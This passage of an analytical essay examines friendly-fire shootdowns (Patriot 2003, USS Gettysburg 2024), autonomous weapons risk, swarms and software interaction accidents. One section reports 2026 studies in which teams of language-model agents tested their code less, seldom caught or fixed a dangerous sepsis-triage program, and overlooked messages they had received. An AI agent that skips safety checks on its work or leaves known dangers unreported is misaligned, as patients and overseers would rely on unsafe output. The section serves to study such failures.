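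On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, but the track was false. Investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode with a target already on the screen, and only the standby setting was keeping them from firing. When the first launcher left standby, it fired. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its seeker, and detected the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew at the time what they had hit.

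The man who said "ready" meant it as preparation, but in the machine's logic it was permission to fire. The launchers, the automatic mode and the interceptor's seeker all worked as designed. The interceptor's design assumed that whatever it found near the predicted point was the target. It is less clear whether the radar failed. It reported an object that did not exist, and whether that was a component failure depends on whether its specification covered that kind of interference.

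The Army had taught its crews to trust the machine. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached this conclusion in its 2005 report on Patriot's performance, and it also found that the system's IFF had performed badly. Its figures show why trust came so easily. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If one counts every sortie as a chance for a mistake, Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 chances. Few operators would lose sleep over that rate. But by Hawley's count there were only 11 engagements in total, and two of them were against friendly aircraft, or 18%. Both figures describe the same events, and they differ so much because nearly everything in view was harmless, as in the invented strike. (The figure of one in 20,000 flatters the system, because many sorties never came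 near a Patriot battery.)

An Army board of inquiry recommended a general's reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was unjust and calls it an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what they were trained to do. The researcher Madeleine Elish would call the director a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system he only partly controlled. The board's view has some merit, because aborting a missile in flight is what the human in this arrangement is there for. Still, he had very little time, and no one seems to have made sure he understood that his order would launch a missile.

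Hawley is less open to the charge of hindsight than most critics, because in 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automatic mode. A technical specialist on the investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened", which is probably too generous. The paper may well have predicted that badly prepared crews would trust the machine too much. It can hardly have predicted the danger with the standby launchers, which arose from an order commanders gave only after the Tornado was lost. A general warning like this can be right for years without helping commanders identify the specific orders they should avoid.

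After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get that permission. The restriction made friendly pilots safer largely by keeping Patriot from defending against missiles, though luckily no more missiles came.

The Army also changed its training, and instructors now teach operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses had not become much longer and that operators still moved on before they were fully proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Software corrections also do not address the demands of the operator's job, which Michael Vane, the general who had asked for the study, described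 as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking ships with missiles and drones. Early on 22 December, local time, the cruiser fired at two of the Truman's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned to land on the carrier. It shot one down and narrowly missed the other. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived.

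Important equipment on the Gettysburg was faulty, so this accident shows how faults combine with assumptions rather than how assumptions cause harm when no part has failed. The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation a year later, and Air Force Times gives the most detailed press account of it.

The cruiser's crew should have been able to tell which aircraft were friendly from IFF and from Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Link 16 had been getting worse for weeks, with regular outages. The IFF equipment failed intermittently and in several ways. Crew members quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* described out-of-date IFF data on their displays, replies that did not appear at all, and replies that the system did not match with other sensors' tracks. According to Business Insider, early in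 the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system meant to let the cruiser work with other units.

The cruiser and the carrier also had little experience of working together. The Gettysburg was responsible for the whole group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and it reached the Red Sea on 18 December. Their training together had included a two-day group sail, which one officer complained was too short to find out that something did not work and try another way.

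#### The night of the shootdown

The carrier's aircraft set off at about 5 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December to strike targets in Yemen. The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the mission, and the plan for defending the group against air attack had not reached every unit. Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9. The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object.

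The threat was real. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* cites a US official who said the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that there were reports of more drones in the air.

As the jets were returning, the watch changed in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs the ship in combat. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. At about the same time, a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shooting. The radar plane overhead was also having trouble with its radar. The crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, so the remaining jets appeared on their displays as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise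 missiles.

The Gettysburg launched two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The first jet was a tanker that had just refuelled the second. The tanker's pilot and weapons officer watched the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone, but then it turned towards them. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet and exploded in the water. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

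The carrier group's lawyer was the first person on its staff to notice that something was badly wrong, after seeing friendly markings on what had been a hostile track. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

#### How a fault and a belief combined

A broken identification friend or foe (IFF) system is dangerous when the crew thinks it works, because they then take the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy. The danger is smaller if they know it is broken, because they will look for other evidence.

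A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that before using IFF the crew thinks there is a 10% chance that an unknown contact is a missile, which gives odds of 1 to 9. A missile never replies to IFF. If the crew believes the equipment works and that a friendly jet fails to show a reply only 2% of the time, it should treat silence as 50 times as likely from a missile as from a jet. The odds become 50 to 9, and the chance that the contact is a missile rises to about 85%. If the crew believes the equipment is faulty and misses half of all friendly replies, it should treat the same silence as only twice as likely from a missile. The odds become 2 to 9, which is a chance of about 18%.

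The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. The sailors going off watch could have corrected this belief by passing on what they knew, which might well have saved the jet even without any repairs.

The investigators also thought that, even without the faulty systems, people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The group lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. The investigators also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot.

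This is a fair criticism of the group as a whole, but it is rather harsh on anyone who had to act after the first launch. The second missile followed within about a minute, so an order to prevent it would have had to come almost at once. The five minutes of silence are still alarming because the ship was targeting a third jet and could have kept shooting. The better chances to intervene came earlier, during planning, at the change of watch and in the weeks when the IFF kept failing.

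The missiles worked, since they went after the aircraft the crew had chosen. The IFF problem was somewhere between a broken part and a mismatch between working parts. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault concerned how the IFF worked with the ship's Aegis combat system, and that it also affected other types of ship. TWZ reports that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting software problems in Aegis. So the crew seems to have been dealing partly with a software flaw that many ships shared, and partly with their own ship's poor condition.

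#### Who answered for it

The investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They added that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented it, and that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had limited his options. He had lost track of what was happening around the ship, and his team had not been able to help him work it out.

Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025, less than six weeks after the shootdown. There is little evidence that this was a punishment, though some accounts present it as one. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) states that his successor "relieved" him, but the Navy uses that word for any handover of command. He had held the post since February 2023, about the normal length of a tour, and officials quoted in *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident*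 (2025) said that he was leaving on schedule. When the Truman's captain lost his job after a collision, two months after the shootdown, the Navy openly gave "loss of confidence" as the reason, but it has given no such reason for Hodges. The Navy says it took action against those involved in the shootdown, but it blacked out the names and the penalties.

More unusually, a senior commander accepted some of the blame in writing. When Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, signed off the investigation, he wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, considering the state of its equipment and its proficiency. He was accepting that it was his job to add up the risks. The failure to do so is close to the central problem of interaction accidents. Different people knew about the IFF faults, the short training, the cruiser's long absence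 and the rushed plan, and each problem may have looked tolerable to whoever was dealing with it.

The Navy was less candid in its public summary. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. It omits IFF and Link 16, although the same page lists a brake and a damper among the causes of two other aircraft losses. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that only people had failed in the shootdown. Newspapers, by contrast, blamed the software for the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

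Faulty equipment can also prevent a friendly-fire loss. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly targeted an American Reaper drone. The warship's missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider.

### Kuwait, 2026

In another friendly-fire incident, in March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks by aircraft, missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. The published facts do not yet support an analysis like the ones above.

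Although "air defences" suggests missiles fired from the ground, unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* thought a Kuwaiti fighter was more likely. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by EurAsian Times, reported that a single pilot had launched three missiles. Neither report is an official finding. It is not public whether the F-15s' IFF was switched on, what the Kuwaiti forces knew of their route, or who authorised the shots. Neither government appears to have published a final report by early December 2026, so we cannot tell whether equipment failed, somebody broke a rule, or the two forces were working from different assumptions.

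On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026), and a full investigation is under way. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's spokesman announced the department would use this phrase from now on instead of "friendly fire". The new term describes only the last step, whereas most of what investigators learned from the Gettysburg's incorrect targeting concerned the weeks before it.

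## What changes when the weapon selects its own targets?

In each of the accidents above, somebody could in principle have stopped the shot. An autonomous weapon removes that person from the choice of target, so a mistake can go further before anyone notices. It need not make mismatched assumptions more common, and it may prevent some human mistakes. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, by the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016), sets out this argument in detail.

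### How far an error can spread

Scharre leaves law and ethics aside and assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions. He defines its damage potential as the damage it could do, when it does not work properly, before a person can correct it. This depends on how destructive each attack is, how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long the correction takes.

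That delay depends on the kind of human control. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each attack. A supervised autonomous weapon carries on unless a person intervenes, as Patriot did in automatic mode. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can intervene until the task is over.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a hidden flaw makes every attack wrong. If a drone makes r attacks a minute, carries m missiles and flies for t minutes before someone stops it, the number of wrong attacks is

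min(m, r × t).

Suppose the drone carries eight missiles and attacks once every two minutes. A supervisor who needs six minutes to understand the problem and stop the drone will be too late to prevent three attacks. Without a radio link, the supervisor can't stop the drone, and it uses all eight missiles. An operator who approves each attack, and sees the result before approving the next, can stop after one. The last column below gives the figures for 50 drones with the same software that meet the same conditions at the same time.

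| Human control | Wrong attacks by one drone | Wrong attacks by 50 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack | 1 | Up to 50 |
| Supervises, stops it after six minutes | 3 | Up to 150 |
| No link | 8 | Up to 400 |

A fleet is more worrying than a single weapon because copies of a program share its flaws, whereas one pilot's mistake doesn't usually spread to other pilots. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. Their onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line, so flying eight aircraft instead of one gave no protection. The engineers knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed how the software would react to it.

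The weak point in the argument is the table's assumption that the operator who approves each attack recognises a mistake when she sees one. She can limit the damage only if she has evidence that the machine lacks and enough time to use it. Scharre accepts that approval can be a formality, and he calls giving an inattentive passenger the steering wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed "merely the illusion of control". A human made the decision on the Gettysburg, and the ship still fired at friendly jets.

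A weapon's design can also limit the damage without human intervention. Scharre compares HARM, a missile that homes in on a radar, with Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area and searches for radars by itself. Each destroys itself when it attacks, so m = 1 and a flawed Harpy can make only one wrong attack. A reusable drone with the same sensor and program could make many. The limit applies to each munition separately, so a hundred Harpies could still make a hundred wrong attacks.

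### Assumptions in training data

Scharre thinks people control an autonomous system in two ways. They can correct it when it goes wrong, or they can predict where it will go wrong and not use it there. With a fully autonomous weapon, they can only predict failures, and learned components make failures harder to predict.

Scharre cites an experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) with networks that recognised ordinary objects about as well as people do. The networks also identified some images as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence, although people would see only static or wavy lines. Scharre is troubled less by the mistakes themselves than by how strange they were. An officer can guess that a colleague might mistake a lorry for a tank in fog and plan for it, but she can't easily guess which pattern of shadows a network will mistake for one. Networks have improved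 enormously since 2015, but their designers still can't list all the conditions under which one will fail.

A commander who uses a weapon that selects its own targets chooses only an area and a category of object, so she has to assume that anything in that category, anywhere in that area, will be an acceptable target whenever the weapon finds it. This assumption can be false even if the weapon classifies every object correctly.

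### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, the evidence from which is summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian operators programmed the drone, a cheap fixed-wing model called Molniya, to fly to the petrol station and pick the final target itself. They say its software could recognise propane tanks.

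The drone crashed before reaching a tank. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

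The explosion and the three civilian deaths are well established. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of recovered hardware showed its Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. But the reporters photographed the modules inside two other drones, and the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians does not appear in the article.

Investigators inferred that nobody was steering the drone. It had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in its group transmitted radio signals. Its computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could examine the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that defined what it should attack. This evidence is consistent, and the inference is probably correct. However, all the evidence comes from one side in the war, and even if the computer could select a target, it may not have done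 so before the drone hit the wall.

It is also unclear what went wrong. If the drone should have been able to climb over the building, a component failed. If nobody had programmed it to allow for buildings of that height, the specification was wrong. Or the recogniser may have steered it towards a tank while the navigation software relied on a clear approach, in which case both parts worked as designed but were incompatible. A human pilot might have seen the building in time, although human pilots also crash drones.

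The case is therefore weak evidence that machines choose targets badly, because the known error was in the drone's flight. "Accident" is also a lenient description, since the operators had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. But the case does illustrate how the human decision changes. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

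### Swarms and teams

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also describes an earlier attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area the operators had selected, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Distinguishing soldiers from others then depends entirely on which area the operators choose.

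In a true swarm, the drones also adjust to one another. Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* that this can make each drone less predictable but the swarm more reliable. If some drones are lost or blocked, others find another way. The argument is plausible, but it concerns how reliably the swarm reaches its objective, which Leveson distinguishes from safety. If someone gives the swarm the wrong objective, greater reliability makes it more likely to achieve that objective.

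Requiring several drones to classify a target the same way adds little protection if the drones are copies. Suppose a swarm attacks a truck only when three drones classify it as military, and each drone wrongly flags 2% of civilian trucks. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly flag only eight in a million civilian trucks (0.02³). But three copies of one network that view the same truck from similar angles will mostly make the same mistake. In the worst case, all three wrongly flag 2% of civilian trucks, which is 2,500 times the rate with independent errors.

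Copies of the same system can also interfere with each other by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine AI agents, all shown the same record, could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents also received the same number, but 7.25 when each received a different one. Gemini groups rose from 5.50 to 7.25. The overall share of agents choosing each option hardly changed, so the different numbers seem to have helped by keeping whole groups from choosing the same option. They had no effect on a third model, Haiku, which always chose the same option. Programs that all switch to the same idle server have a similar problem.

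Two larger studies from late 2026 compare groups of AI agents with a single agent. The agents run on large language models and do civilian tasks.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, and the researchers deliberately made it impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so treating the 27 patients needed to meet the 95% target brought the average to $1,445. The researchers ran each combination of model and team about 30 times and measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

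Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A good result on one task is a poor guide to results on another. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

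The coders mostly kept to the modules the manager had assigned them. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, less often discovered that it was dangerous, and less often tried to fix it when they did. On the sepsis task, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Similarly, the AWACS controllers over Iraq thought that Army helicopters were mostly someone else's responsibility.

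Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most effective approach combined a written safety specification from the manager with one coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any module. The evidence is limited because the three behaviours explained much less of the gap on the recommender task, and because all five models came from Anthropic, where two of the four authors work.

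In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents that each work for a different person but have to share something with a single agent acting for everyone. They tested 77 scenarios with up to five models. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose members could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Many team members never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

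Communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases with shared patient notes alone, and in 69.5% when they could also send messages. In another setting, agents placed a group order or booking that was meant to respect one person's special request. In at least 94% of runs, someone had sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the message in front of it when it placed the order in only 47–67% of runs. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they reran them without the check. Similarly, information that the IFF was faulty was available aboard the Gettysburg but had not reached the sailors at the consoles.

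Armed drones differ from office assistants, however. Their software is usually much narrower than a language model, and a swarm normally serves one commander. Both studies also used tasks in which the agents could not satisfy every demand. They are therefore less useful for estimating how often swarms would go wrong than for showing that engineers must test the group even after finding that one unit behaves safely. The closest military parallel to the work of Paliskara and colleagues may be a coalition whose members' drones share airspace but answer to different commanders.

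### When an update changes one part

Weapon software also changes throughout its life. Scharre cites industry-wide estimates of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. Engineers will keep correcting them, and each correction puts a new part into an old system. When engineers check that the new part is a safe replacement, they can test it only against the assumptions they know about.

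In a well-documented example from finance, the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new software to send orders to the stock market on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed it on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The new code reused a flag, a kind of on-off switch, that had once activated a function now obsolete but still present on the eighth server. When customers' orders arrived with the flag switched on, that server kept sending orders to the market because it did not register that the customers' orders had already been filled.

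The firm's staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made the problem worse because those servers now used the old function too. In 45 minutes the system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million, according to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The staff had naturally assumed that going back to the previous version was safe, as it had been until the flag's meaning changed.

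An air force that updates its drones in batches would have a similar mixture of old and new programs for a while. Retraining a network is an especially awkward update because it can change the network's output on images unrelated to the fault the engineers wanted to correct.

### Machines built by rivals

Machines from different makers can collide even when they belong to the same navy. In July 2025, the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one of them stalled. Reuters reported the following month that while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from competing firms, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat approaches at high speed, hits a wave, rides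 over the other's foredeck and appears to continue on its course. Weeks earlier, an accident in another test had thrown the captain of a support boat into the water.

TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), which summarises the Reuters report, attributes the incidents to software problems, communication failures and human error. The collision therefore probably had mixed causes. The stall looks like a component failure, but it doesn't explain why a second boat hit the stalled one.

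The Navy could ask both firms how their boats behave, but enemies do not exchange specifications or guarantee how their systems will behave. An enemy that discovers an assumption behind a weapon's design will try to make it false. Scharre mentions tricking a system by sending it false data and by exploiting its predictable habits.

Harm can also arise without any trick. Imagine that two hostile states, neither of which wants a fight, send out patrol drones with alert levels from 0 to 5, and that a drone fires at level 5. State A's drone goes one level higher than the drone facing it, while state B's drone matches whatever it faces. In each state's tests against a passive opponent, A's drone rises to 1 and stays there, and B's stays at 0, so both look safe. When the two drones meet, A goes to 1, B follows, A goes to 2, B follows, and so on, until A's drone reaches level 5 on the ninth move.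 If each move takes two seconds, it fires after 18 seconds.

The best-known real case of rival programs interfering with each other is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. At its lowest that afternoon, the Dow Jones index of American shares was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. It lost about 600 of those points within about five minutes and regained most of them within half an hour.

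The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their joint explanation that September. A fund company was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It was designed on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster into a market with few real buyers. The fall stopped after the exchange's safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

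The exchange's owner, CME Group, disputed this account, saying that the fund's sales were a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but many economists doubt that one trader could have had so large an effect. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), found that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. This fits an interaction accident well, since the programs kept trading as usual in a market where doing so had become harmful. Sarao's part, whatever its size, shows that such an accident may also involve deliberate manipulation.

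War differs from the market crash in several ways, most of which make it more dangerous. The traders all used an exchange that could pause everyone at once, but no authority can do that to two armies. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices that afternoon, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Trading programs interact every day, which gives their designers a great deal of experience with one another's programs, while opposing weapons may first interact in a real confrontation. However, most military escalation would be slower than a market crash, because drones have to fly to their targets and eventually run out of ammunition, and this might leave people time to step in.

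### Would people make fewer mistakes?

None of this proves that people would do better. Scharre notes that human drivers kill more than 30,000 people a year in the United States, that autopilots have made flying safer, and that soldiers kill civilians and comrades by mistake and sometimes commit atrocities. A good target-recognition system might well have told a Black Hawk from a Hind in 1994. The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons without human involvement, while some experts argue that they are safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026).

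Both sides can be right, because the average can improve while the worst case gets worse. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks in a campaign. Human operators choose the wrong target 2% of the time, more or less independently, so they make about 20 mistakes and almost never more than 40. Autonomous weapons normally choose wrongly 0.5% of the time, or about 5 mistakes, but there is a 1% chance that the campaign exposes a flaw shared by the whole fleet, which leads to 400 wrong attacks before anyone can stop it. On average the autonomous weapons make about 9 mistakes (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 400), fewer than half as many as the humans, but independent human errors would practically never add up to 400 in one campaign.

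With these numbers, the machines remain better on average if the chance of a shared flaw is below about 4%. Much of the disagreement is about how large that chance is, which nobody knows. Trials can measure the 0.5% quite well, but they estimate the chance of a shared flaw poorly, because the dangerous flaws appear only in conditions the trials left out.

Scharre prefers to combine people and machines wherever possible, with machines supplying speed and precision and a person able to stop them. This requires enough time for the person to act. Patriot crews lacked that time against the Scuds in 1991. An army that faces faster weapons will be tempted to remove the pause for approval, even if it would rather keep it.

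## Can such accidents be foreseen and prevented?

When a weapon acts too fast for anyone to stop it, safety depends on what people do before they launch it. Scholars have argued since the 1980s about whether that can ever be enough.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents no matter how well people run them. These systems are tightly coupled, and they also have what he called interactive complexity: their parts affect one another in ways operators can neither foresee nor quickly understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads to the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons had both properties.

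Perrow's main reason is that these systems need both central and local control, which he thought no organisation could provide at once. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time for discussion and a local improvisation can wreck the whole system, while complexity requires local control because only the people closest to the trouble can work out what is happening. Extra safety devices don't solve the problem, since each one adds interactions of its own. Perrow called such accidents normal without meaning that they would be frequent, just as death is normal although each person dies only once.

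Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which seemed to prove Perrow wrong. On an American aircraft carrier, for example, orders normally come down through the ranks, but even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing that looks unsafe. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams, 2021) summarises the answer to Perrow: these organisations spread decision-making across their members, and use a shared culture and constant training to keep everyone working towards the same goals.

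Submarines provide some of the best evidence for this view. The US Navy lost 16 of them outside combat between 1915 and 1963, the last being USS Thresher, which sank with 129 people on board. It then set up the SUBSAFE programme, which requires documented proof for every part and process that keeps water out or helps a flooded submarine to surface. The Navy has since lost one submarine, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. Better technology probably explains some of the improvement. The programme is also deliberately limited to flooding and recovery from it, and certified submarines have run into undersea mountains.

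The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Few organisations have had more money, discipline or reason to be careful, so the case should have favoured the optimists, but Sagan found a long series of near-accidents. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm that ordered fighters into the air. The pilots, whose aircraft carried nuclear weapons, knew there would be no practice alarms during the crisis, so they assumed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway flashing his lights.

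None of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion. Sagan's critics took this as a sign that the safeguards worked, while Sagan thought luck had played a large part. The historical record fits both readings, which is a serious weakness in the debate. Both sides can always explain away contrary evidence, normal accident theorists by saying that the accident has not happened yet, and high reliability theorists by saying that an organisation which had one was no longer highly reliable.

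Williams describes how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by taking time into account. On this view, high-reliability theory explains how organisations resist Snook's practical drift, and Perrow's theory applies once the drift has gone too far. Shrivastava and colleagues call the inevitability of accidents "immaterial for practical purposes", because the expected wait for an accident may be longer than the system's life. Suppose a weapon system has a one in a thousand chance of a disaster each year. Over 30 years of service, the chance is about 3%, which many governments would accept. For a hundred such systems operating independently over the same 30 years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 95%.

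Leveson, Dulac and Marais criticise both sides for tending to treat reliability as if it were safety. In their view, the carriers do not refute Perrow, because carriers have more slack than the systems his theory describes. A pilot can abandon a landing and try again, and in peacetime a captain can postpone flying in bad weather. They also argue that Perrow treats complexity and coupling almost as facts of nature, although engineers choose much of both. They seem right about this, which makes the problem look more tractable. But armed forces have less freedom to choose than a chemical company does. If an enemy builds faster missiles, a navy that would prefer a slow, loosely coupled defence may be unable to rely on one.

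### Causes in the design office

Both theories deal mostly with weapons that are already in service. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that many accidents begin years earlier, when an armed force buys its software. American military projects have typically followed a "waterfall" model, in which contractors write the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the system. The people who will use it have little say until the tests, when it is too late or too expensive to change the design.

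In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they had not given it priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long without restarting it.

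Ding compares three accidents with one success. In one of the accidents, in July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded it as climbing. The display had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, sometimes on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served in the Vietnam War, had pressed for such an indicator in the 1970s and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. The 153-page official investigation does not mention RCA.

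The same mistake may also have come from a pure mismatch. According to one reconstruction, Aegis gave the airliner a new track number, and its old number went to an American naval aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received accurate information about the naval aircraft instead of the airliner. Some investigators called this a freak occurrence, as Perrow's theory would predict. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen the danger of renumbering tracks automatically, or at least had the system alert the operator.

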